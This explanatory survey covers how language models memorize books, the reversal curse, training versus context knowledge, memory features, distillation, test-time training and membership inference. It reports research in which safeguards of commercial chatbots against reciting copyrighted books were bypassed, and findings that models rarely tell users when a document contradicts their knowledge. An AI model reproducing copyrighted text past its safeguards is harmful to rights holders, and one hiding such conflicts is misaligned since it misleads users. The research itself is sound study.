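In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book a few characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of the text, would produce exactly the next 50. Most models had memorized little of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6 percent of the passages in Books3, a collection of pirated books that includes all 200.

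Books varied widely around that average. In Llama 3.1 70B, passages with a probability of at least 1 percent covered 91 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*. The model could generate almost all of the Harry Potter novel from its first few words. As a control, the researchers tested books published in 2025, after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to counting as memorized.

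Exact matching also misses some memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no chance of reproducing exactly under the test's settings but an 86 percent chance of reproducing with at most five token edits.

Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they have safeguards against reciting books and outsiders can't inspect their probabilities. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the best single runs for the first Harry Potter novel:

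| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage | Safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | Not for the initial request |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | Not for the initial request |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

Most runs on other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less. A novel from July 2025, which the models could not have trained on, produced no match. The percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 percent may reflect its safeguards more than its memory. All four models have since been replaced by newer ones, which may behave differently.

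A more recent paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce as much as 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid. The measurement counts any matching run of five words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also pools 100 outputs for every excerpt, and each prompt includes a detailed summary of the excerpt. Cooper co-wrote the other book studies and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection is sound, because without the same test on unseen books there is no way to tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is coincidence. Cooper accepts that the longest matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which are hundreds of words long, are genuine.

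### Does the model contain the text?

Courts in Germany and England have reached opposite conclusions about whether particular models contain copies of works, and researchers disagree about the underlying technical question.

The best argument that a model can contain a book is that when it reproduces the book from its first few words, the rest of the text must come from the weights. The opening of *Harry Potter* doesn't specify the next 300 pages, and chance doesn't supply them either if the software always chooses tokens by a fixed rule. Lemley and Cooper concede that nobody can point to the particular weights that hold the novel. But the same weights also support everything else the model does, and a compressed file can hold a text without being readable. In information theory, good prediction amounts to compression, and near-perfect prediction of one book is a very compact way to store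 it.

Morris and colleagues object that producing a text doesn't prove memorization. With the right prompt, a model can output almost any string, and it can add two numbers without having trained on that sum. Liu and colleagues found that models could complete passages even after every exact copy had been deleted from the training data. This seems to support the objection, though near-copies account for many of the completions. The objection is a good reason to distrust short or predictable matches, but it can't explain why Llama reproduces almost all of one novel when comparable unseen books yield nothing similar.

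A better objection is that a model's weights assign some probability to an enormous range of texts, including books that nobody has written yet. A model therefore can't contain a text just because it could produce it with some tiny probability. Someone has to choose how high the probability must be, and the weights don't determine that threshold.

Counting bits makes the disagreement easier to resolve. Suppose two people have the same model and the same 50 tokens of a book, and one wants to send the other the next 50. If the model gives that passage a probability of one half, the sender needs to send only about one bit. If the probability is 10⁻²¹, the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, the sender needs about 70 bits. With Llama 3.1 70B, fewer than 7 bits are enough for passages covering 91 percent of *Harry Potter*. It is therefore reasonable to say that the model contains most of that novel,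 though it would be misleading to say so of *Sandman Slim*. Much of *The Da Vinci Code* falls in between, because the model has a measurable trace of the wording but a reader would have to supply much of the information needed to recover it.

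## How models use facts from training and facts from context

A model may be able to use a fact it learned in training in only some ways, but it can usually do much more with a fact in its context. The best-known example is the reversal curse. A model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't answer a question that goes from B to A, but it does so easily when the statement is in its context.

### The reversal curse

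Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the effect its name. They invented celebrities and wrote statements about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 paraphrases of each statement. For 30 of the celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model depended almost entirely on whether a question followed the order in the training data:

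| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. For reversed questions, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models whose training data included other facts in both orders. But when the prompt included the statement, the same GPT-3 model reversed it correctly every time, and even a 350-million-parameter version got at least 96 percent right.

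The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't check GPT-4's training data and GPT-4 may have refused questions about private individuals. However, Llama models that weren't trained to refuse questions had the same problem.

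Even much more training data doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their original order. Those models did far better on reversed questions.

### Why the order matters

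A likely cause is the loss function. Each training step on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes the description more probable given the name, but doesn't reward the model for predicting the name from the description.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this by hiding parts of each statement during training, so that models sometimes had to predict the first name from the rest. These models could answer many reversed questions. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy on reversed questions fell to zero on all three datasets where they could run the comparison. They also looked for a link inside the models between a fact and its reverse, but a simple classifier could not tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. This suggests that the models had stored each fact twice rather than once in a reversible form,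 though the classifier could have missed a more complicated link.

But the transformer, the standard design for language models, doesn't rule out reversal. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) trained ordinary transformers in which every person or thing had a single dedicated symbol instead of a name made of tokens. After training on many other facts in both directions, these models could reverse new ones with high accuracy. Wang and Sun suggest that normal models represent a person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer to be predicted, and that learning about people with similar names interferes. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that reversal failures persist even in models that process text in both directions. The order of prediction clearly matters, but researchers still disagree about the cause.

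### The same material by fine-tuning and in context

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two routes more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025). They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented material either by fine-tuning or by putting all or much of the training set in its context. They scored each question by checking which of several candidate answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the candidates.

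Their richest dataset started from 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense in place of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The researchers spread the facts over 2,200 short, encyclopedia-like documents and tested four things:

- **Rephrasings:** the model had to recognize a trained fact in new words but in the same order.
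- **Reversals:** from "gruds are a type of abmes", it had to infer that abmes include gruds.
- **Syllogisms:** from "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", it had to infer that gruds are rony.
- **Held-out categories:** the documents gave only a category's parent, and the model had to infer everything else about it.

On the original celebrity data, Gemini was nearly perfect on reversals when the facts were in its context. After fine-tuning on the facts instead, it scored close to zero, which is worse than guessing among the four candidate answers. The fine-tuned model always favored the names it had been trained to produce, so its score reflects that bias as well as missing knowledge.

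On the nonsense categories, context had a modest advantage over training for rephrasings and a larger one for reversals and syllogisms. It barely helped with held-out categories, which remained difficult whether the facts came from training or context. A separate set of 100 simple comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", also showed a smaller advantage for context than the celebrity data did.

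Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when a fact belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, the training data might include "birds include eagles" but never "eagles are a type of bird". If they also include "eagles have wings", the model has another way to connect eagles with birds. An isolated fact about an invented celebrity has no related facts to provide such a connection.

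The researchers also closed much of the gap by changing the training data. They had a model rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and draw inferences from documents with the rest of the dataset in its context, then added the results to the fine-tuning data. In many tests, fine-tuning on this expanded data worked better than putting the original material in context. But some of the added sentences were reversals, so the fine-tuned model may have learned the reversed facts directly without becoming any better at reversing others.

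The experiment used only one model, which Google has since replaced. The material given in training and in context also wasn't always quite the same. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in context because the model handled longer inputs poorly. Nonsense words may also have made the context condition harder. The size of the gap could therefore differ in other experiments, although other researchers have found both parts of the basic result in other models.

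### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can get around the problem, because a fact that a model recalls and writes down becomes part of its context. *Latent learning* (2025) argued that bringing past information back into context lets a model reason with it more flexibly.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about them. On syllogisms, the model did nearly as well as it did with all the material in context. It also did well on a second collection of invented facts that the reasoning training hadn't covered. Adding inferences to the training data for the first collection didn't help with the second, which supports the suspicion that added inferences mostly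 teach particular answers.

Strict reversals, where no other fact can help, were much harder. In one example, the model had to name the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through the invented celebrities one by one, recalling that Cassidy Hammond was an architect and Tessa Montgomery a hoverboard racer, and checked each description against the question. Each step went from name to description, the direction the model had trained on, so it never had to reverse a fact.

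This approach beat fine-tuning without reasoning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. But accuracy on the first attempt remained low, and the model still did best when the facts were in context. The method works only if the model produces the right name while reasoning, and the researchers had made that easier by training it to produce random names from the list. For a question about a real but obscure person, the model would have to search a far longer list.

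Reasoning also helps models recall real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to that fact and had it supply the missing answer. Then they asked about the fact without the passage, using two direct and two reversed questions. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent. With reasoning, models built for it recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20 percent of those they apparently hadn't stored.

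These recall failures are less severe than they sound, because a model passed only if it answered all four questions correctly most of the time. A model that reliably answered in one direction but not the other counted as failing. Models still had trouble with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent from the most popular ones. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

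Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when they were multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. But a multiple-choice question includes the right name, so a model can start from that name and use the direction it learned, as it did in the search for the free-diver. The result shows that the model can access the fact, but not that it has stored the fact in both directions.

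Reasoning can help a model answer factual questions that need no deduction, such as where a band played its first concert. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons. The first is that extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent. The second is that recalling related facts helps further. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. Given this list as input, the model kept most of the benefit with reasoning turned off. However, a model may invent related facts, and when this one did, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

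### When the weights and the context disagree

Models tend to hold on to familiar facts more firmly than unfamiliar ones. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured this with a persuasion score, which compares a model's answers to a question q with and without a context c:

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) ÷ p(a | q)]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The score is zero if the context leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, and it rises as they shift. The average score over many contexts is the susceptibility of the person or thing in the question. In a test of one model from the open Pythia family, names that appeared more often in the training data had lower susceptibility.

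Kim and colleagues investigated what kind of training data produces this pattern. They used the invented biographies described earlier and varied three properties of the data: whether documents repeated facts, whether the repetitions sometimes disagreed, and whether some people appeared much more often than others. Only the combination of all three produced balanced use of both sources:

| Training data | Can the model use context about new people? | Which source wins in a conflict? |
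|---|---|---|
| Each fact once per document | No | Weights |
| Facts repeated within documents | Yes | Context, even for well-learned facts |
| Repetition with 1% errors | Poorly by the end (31.5% accuracy) | Increasingly the weights |
| Repetition, 1% errors and uneven frequency | Yes (84.0% accuracy) | Weights for common people, context for rare ones |

When a document first mentions a birth date, the model can predict it only from its weights. If the date appears again, the model can copy it from earlier in the document, so training on repeated facts encourages copying. Occasional errors in the documents make copying less reliable than recalling a well-learned fact. Copying remains useful for people who rarely appear in the training data, because the model never learns their details well enough to do without the context. Developers normally try to remove repetition and errors from training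 data, but these results suggest that removing all of them could have a downside.

These experiments used a small model and very uniform text, but Kim and colleagues found a similar progression in versions of Pythia saved at different stages of training. Earlier versions tended to answer from the context, and later ones from the weights. Fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses can reverse this shift. The largest Pythia model they tested gave its trained answer in 87 percent of conflicts before this fine-tuning and 18 percent afterwards.

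This may help explain why current chatbots defer so readily to what they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed models a single false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director, and then asked a question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the model's own answer appeared in the conversation before the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. In that setting, models were less likely to adopt the false answer on popular subjects. Telling models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6 and 71 percent, depending on the model.

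In the simplest version, the models may have deferred to the false sentence almost every time without believing it, because a statement followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, where the correct answer is the one in the text. The large effect of the instructions supports this interpretation. Earlier studies disagreed about how strongly models stick to facts from training when the context contradicts them, and Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement arose because researchers wrote the false text and framed the task differently.

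Models also often fail to tell the user that a document conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took questions that five recent models could reliably answer and wrote plausible documents supporting wrong answers. They also used material from two existing test sets. The models usually followed the document, except on one of the existing sets, whose false claims were more obvious. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user, so someone who reads only the final answer may not learn of it.

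Results from short prompts may not apply to long documents. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, report that knowledge from training influences a model's output more as the context gets longer.

### Recall and copying inside the model

Researchers partly understand how models retrieve facts from training and from context. Their explanation involves a transformer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position.

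When a model completes the prompt "The Dunmarrow Bridge opened in" with no article in the input, attention first combines the tokens of the name into a representation of the bridge. Feed-forward layers, mainly in the middle of the model, then add associated facts, such as the opening year. Later attention heads carry the relevant fact to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealized version of this process, in which the weights connecting a representation of Michael Jordan to other features encode facts about him. If facts are stored under the name in this way, a question that gives only the description does not activate them, which fits the reversal curse.

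When the article is in the input, attention can retrieve the year directly. The simplest copying mechanism is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes related heads that copy information from long contexts, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that much of the copying machinery is the same for common and rare inputs. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) points out that copying requires the model to select the right source as well as transfer its content. The source can be anywhere earlier in the input, so a model can find the bridge's name from its year as well as the year from the name.

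Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying answers from context and recalling them from training. They recorded a model's activations when a false answer appeared in a relevant sentence and in an irrelevant one, then calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, made it ignore false context and give the answer it had learned in training in up to 66 percent of cases on one set of questions. Subtracting the difference made it copy an irrelevant answer in up to 34 percent.

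Although these percentages may seem to show the opposite, the paper's title describes copying as easier to induce than recall because copying needed a much smaller change and could be triggered at more places in the input. Restoring recall worked only at the tokens of the false answer and made the model's text less fluent.

This picture is incomplete. The switching experiments used models with 1 or 2 billion parameters and very short answers, and the effects were much weaker in the smallest model. Jeripity Venkata notes that the attention heads linked with memory and those linked with context have different main functions but aren't limited to them. The account also covers only one fact at a time. When a model reasons at length, it may recall a fact from its weights, write it down and then copy it from its own text, so one answer can use both mechanisms.

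### "It fails the question, so it never saw the fact"

People often infer from a wrong answer that the fact wasn't in the training data. The argument needs three premises:

1. If the fact had been in the training data, it would still be in the weights.
2. If it were in the weights, this question would be enough for the model to recall it.
3. If the model could recall it, it would give it as the answer.

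None of these is generally true. Small models, for example, often fail to store facts from their training data. Calderon and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85 percent of the Wikipedia facts they tested, compared with 23 percent for the version with 27 billion. Wikipedia is a standard source of training data, so limited capacity explains the difference much better than missing text does.

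The weakest of the three assumptions is that a model will produce a stored fact in response to any question about it. This fails for reversed questions and for many rare facts, and a model may answer correctly only after reasoning. A model that can recall a fact may still not give it as the answer. For example, it may decline to discuss a private person, or follow a document in its context that contradicts what it learned.

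A wrong answer is weaker evidence that a fact was missing from training if the model often fails on facts it did train on. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed on about 17 percent of stored facts when the question was direct and 26 percent when it was reversed. Suppose a fact has a 99 percent chance of having been in the training data, and a model always fails on facts it has never seen. A failure on the direct question then raises the 1 percent chance that the fact was absent to about 6 percent, while a failure on the reversed question raises it to only about 4 percent. In the original reversal experiment, a wrong answer to a reversed question about an invented celebrity was almost no evidence, because GPT-3 failed almost every reversed question about facts it had just trained on.

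A tester can get better evidence of whether a fact was in the training data by asking about it in both directions, letting the model reason, offering multiple-choice answers and supplying the text that normally precedes the fact. If a large model fails all of these tests on a widely reported fact, the fact was probably missing from its training data. For an obscure fact, the same failures may only mean that training on it had too weak an effect for the tests to detect.

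## Borderline cases: memory features, distillation and training at test time

Some systems carry information from one conversation into the next, and others change a model's weights while it works on a request. Calling either process "training" or "context" can mislead, so it helps to ask where each system keeps the information, how long it lasts, whom it affects, and what deletes it.

### Memory in chat products

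Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is writing a history of the Dunmarrow Bridge, which opened in 1934. A month later, in a new chat, the chatbot mentions the year. Its weights need not have changed, even though it seems to have learned something. The software saved a note or kept the old chat, picked it out as relevant to the new chat, and put it in the context.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of these notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many chats into a single record and revises it over time. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The model then gets a rewritten version of what the user typed, and the rewriting may have introduced mistakes.

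Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it can also search old chats, and each search appears in the new chat as a tool call. Because the notes are ordinary text, an experimental feature lets users move them to another company's AI service. Anthropic also offers developers who build agents a memory tool that keeps notes in files and automatically adds an instruction telling the model to read them before doing anything else.

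With ChatGPT's saved memories and Claude's current memory feature, deleting a chat may not delete the notes that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory to delete the saved memory, the original chat and any other source that contains it. The company may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information but doesn't delete the source.

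### Conversations that become training data

On personal accounts, the setting that allows OpenAI to train on chats also covers remembered information. If the developer later trains on the chat about the bridge, the model trained on it is usually a later version than the one that had it in context. That later version may answer "1934" to someone who has never met the user.

That outcome is far from certain, since one chat among trillions of tokens may leave no detectable trace. Deleting the chat before training can keep it out of the data, but deleting it afterwards does not change the trained weights. The same applies to the notes, because a note about the bridge could enter the training data even if the chat did not.

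### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used it to get the effect of a long prompt without taking up space in the context window.

Fine-tuning a model on a prompt makes it more likely to write text like the prompt, whereas prompting gets it to write what would come after the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on instructions to be polite might produce more such instructions instead of being polite.

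In context distillation, a "teacher" model has the prompt C in its input, and a "student", which usually starts as a copy of the teacher, does not. Training adjusts the student's weights θ until its output probabilities match the teacher's:

L(θ) = Σ p₀(X | C) log [p₀(X | C) ÷ p(X; θ)]

The sum runs over possible outputs X, and p₀ is the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. Suppose C is the article about the bridge, and the teacher gives "1934" a probability of 98 percent when asked for the opening year. Without the article, the student gives "1934" a probability of 1 percent. If we treat all other answers as one, the loss is about 4.4. When the student's probability reaches 90 percent, the loss is about 0.05.

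Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, also distilled the model's reasoning. They gave a model instructions and a task, let it work in a scratchpad, and then trained it to give the same final answer from the task alone. When they distilled worked examples of turning questions into database queries, the model did 9 percent better than when they trained it directly on the examples. They could also distill more examples than fit in the context window by splitting them over several rounds.

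A distilled model can do at least as well as a prompted one. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trained the student on its own outputs rather than the teacher's. On math problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 percent with no added context, 77.6 percent with helpful context in its input, and 79.7 percent after distillation, without the context. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes the prompted model as an upper limit for this kind of training. The student's lead of about two points is weak evidence against that limit, but the student clearly kept most of the benefit of the context.

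Distillation counts as training exposure to the prompt because information derived from the prompt changed the weights. But a search of the training data might not find the prompt's wording, since the student trains only on the answers. The owl-loving teacher experiment had the same structure, except that its training data were lists of numbers.

### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, a system trains on the user's input before or while it answers. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a deliberately crippled transformer that has no attention layers. At each step this model can use only the current token to predict the next one, so by the end of an article it has no access to the beginning. To give it a memory, the system treats the input as training data. The model predicts each token, and the system calculates the loss ℓₜ and updates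 the weights W before moving on:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

This is the update rule from ordinary training, applied to the text the user just supplied. The model then answers with the final weights, which now hold some information about the article.

Practical systems usually update only some of the weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates the last matrix in the feed-forward blocks of an existing model. Researchers call the weights that change "fast weights". *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) treats them as a memory of one particular sequence and keeps the "slow" weights from earlier training fixed. In such a system, the article about the bridge is both input and training data, so context exposure and training exposure happen at once. If the system discards the fast weights after the reply, neither exposure has a lasting effect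 on the model.

Self-editing models can make more durable changes. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* mentions a method called SEAL, in which the model writes its own fine-tuning data. If the operator trains the model on this data and keeps the updated weights, a fact from one task can affect every later task that uses them. The operator could also keep a separate copy of the weights for each user or discard the changes.

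Some products that seem to learn on the spot only choose among components trained earlier. According to Fortune (2026), the startup Adaption Labs changes a model's behavior as the model responds, without changing its core weights. One of its methods is to use the user's request to select from a collection of adapters, which are often small models already trained on small datasets.

### Trained prefixes and stored caches

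When a transformer processes a document, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The software saves these in a "KV cache" so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each later token. An ordinary KV cache is only a record of computations on the input, but it can be huge. The startup Engram (2026) gives the example of a 70,000-word contract that takes up about 400 kilobytes as text but can exceed 100 gigabytes in a model's working memory.

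A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that developers produce by training. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. The developer splits a collection of documents into chunks and has a model write questions and answers about each one.
2. A teacher model processes each conversation with the relevant chunk in its context.
3. A student model, identical except that it has the Cartridge instead of the chunk, learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training changes only the numbers in the Cartridge and leaves all the model's weights alone.

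The result is 10 to 100 times shorter than the original text. When a user asks a question, the software loads this shorter version in front of the question, as if the model had just processed the documents.

A Cartridge fits neither definition of exposure. It is trained on a set of documents, but this training doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has had no training exposure to them. The model has had no context exposure either, because the documents' text in the input is replaced by numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Yet the model can answer questions about the documents.

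*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) trains a model to compress any new prompt into a few special tokens in one pass, which avoids training a separate prefix for each prompt. *MoNe* (2026) combines a trained prefix with test-time training. It updates fast weights as it processes a long document, then uses them to produce "memory tokens" for a main model whose own weights never change. The document therefore changes some of the system's weights, but it reaches the main model only as input.

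### In-context learning as a temporary weight update

A theoretical result seems to make all context exposure a kind of training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a model with a text in its context gives the same output as a model without the text but with slightly different weights.

The proof concerns an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The first step of the feed-forward network multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. Now define a change to W:

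ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², it follows that:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

The changed weights therefore give exactly the same result without the context as the original weights give with it. For example, suppose the weight and the layer's input are single numbers. If the weight is 5 and the context changes the input from 2 to 3, the result rises from 10 to 15. Leaving the input at 2 and raising the weight to 7.5 would also give 15.

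The proof requires that a is not zero. Many other changes to W would also work, but this one is the smallest by a standard measure of size. In a realistic transformer, part of the attention output bypasses the feed-forward network, so the equivalence also requires a change to a bias term. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to a more realistic block design.

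Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to models without such bias terms, such as Gemma and Llama, provided that certain internal values are not zero. They asked Gemma 3 1B for a weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and changed the weights instead. At full precision, the two versions chose the same token at every step. At lower precision, they agreed 87.5 percent of the time, until the researchers switched to a more stable formula.

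The equivalence is real, but prompting doesn't train the model. Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware never computes the weight change, so the stored weights stay the same.

The calculated change also works only for one token in one context. In the example above, the context might raise another token's input from 4 to 5. The result would then be 25, and matching it without the context would take a weight of 6.25 instead of 7.5. A matrix can match the results for more tokens at once than a single number can, but in general no fixed change reproduces a context exactly for every token. Goldwaser and colleagues therefore recalculated the change at every step, each time first running the model on the full context. Dherin and colleagues found a fixed change that approximated a context well, but their model was a one-layer transformer trained on simple regression problems.

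The comparison with gradient descent also needs care. Dherin and colleagues show that adding context tokens one at a time produces a series of weight changes that has the form of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of changes can take this form with a suitable choice of loss. There is better evidence in special cases. In a simplified model with hand-picked weights, the context has exactly the effect of one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. In a trained transformer, also on regression, the calculated changes pointed in much the same direction as those from actual fine-tuning.

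The basic equivalence holds even for a model with random weights, which can't learn anything useful from a prompt. It therefore can't explain by itself why trained models are good at using context. It also doesn't imply that training on a statement has the same effects as putting it in the prompt. The weight change that reproduces a prompt's effect differs from the one that fine-tuning on the same text would produce, so the equivalence is consistent with the reversal curse.

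### The cases compared

The answers below describe typical designs. An operator could, for instance, save fast weights that most systems would discard.

| Case | Where is the information? | How long does it last? | Whom does it affect? | What deletes it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product memory | In notes or old chats, which the software copies into the input | Until someone deletes it or the software revises it | One user, sometimes only within one project | Deleting the note and every source that could restore it |
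| Chats used for training | In the weights of a later model | As long as that model is in use | Potentially everyone who uses that model | Retraining without the chats, or unlearning if it works |
| Context distillation | In the student's weights or an adapter | Until the operator replaces them | Everyone who uses the student | Restoring the old weights or removing the adapter |
| Test-time training | In fast weights | Usually one input | Whoever made the request | Resetting the fast weights |
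| Self-editing | In edited weights | As long as the operator keeps them | Everyone who uses that copy | Restoring an earlier copy |
| Trained cache | In a file separate from the model | As long as the operator keeps the file | Everyone whose requests load it | Deleting the file |

### A difference of kind or of degree?

One view is that weights and inputs are simply different things. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, Loomba and Leong (2026), two lawyers writing about privacy, take this view of product memory, describing an AI system that remembers someone as only reading selected notes. This is right about ChatGPT and Claude, so a user who wants the bridge forgotten should look for notes and old chats, and doesn't need to ask for a new model unless the developer has also trained on that text.

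Fast weights are a problem for the view that training exposure and context exposure always differ in kind. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) traces them back to 1992 and groups them with several newer designs that keep a compact state, which is updated as the model processes earlier tokens and used when it processes later ones. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* cites formal proofs that one type of test-time training is a form of linear attention, a simplified version of the usual attention layer. The same numbers can then count as weights in one description and as temporary activations in the other, and a difference in kind should not depend on which description an engineer prefers.

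The rival view, that only persistence and scope matter, handles some cases better. A note kept about a user for five years matters more to her than a weight change discarded after one reply, although only the weight change involves training. The results on context distillation also suggest that the same information can have much the same effect whether it is in the weights or in the context.

But persistence and scope can't be all that matters. Suppose one company puts a system prompt in every request for a year, and another distills the same prompt into its model and serves that model for a year. The prompt affects every customer for the same length of time in both cases. The first company can still read its prompt, change a line and see the effect on the next request, while the second has to retrain its model. The second may also get side effects, since Sun and colleagues found that training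 on a text changed unrelated answers far more than putting it in the prompt did.

Where a system stores information can also affect how well the system works. *Cartridges* (2025) compared a trained cache with a LoRA adapter, which changes how the model's own weights act. The cache did better on tasks like those it was trained for and on others. An operator could keep either for a year and load it for the same customers, so persistence and scope don't explain the difference.

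In an ordinary chatbot, whose weights stay fixed while it answers, training and context differ in kind, and people who confuse them look for their data in the wrong place. For fast weights and trained caches, whether something counts as training or context depends on what one includes in "the model", and the four questions are more informative than the label. A fifth question is also needed, which is whether a person can read what the system stored. An operator can quickly delete a Cartridge about the bridge, but can't read it to check whether it has the right year.

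## Testing whether a text was in the training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders who want to know whether the Dunmarrow Bridge article was included have to look for signs of it in the model's behavior. Researchers call this membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the idea to machine learning as a privacy problem. One of the paper's datasets held hospital discharge records, so finding that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they had been a patient. Authors and publishers now hope to use similar tests in copyright disputes, where a false positive would mean accusing a developer of training on a text it didn't use.

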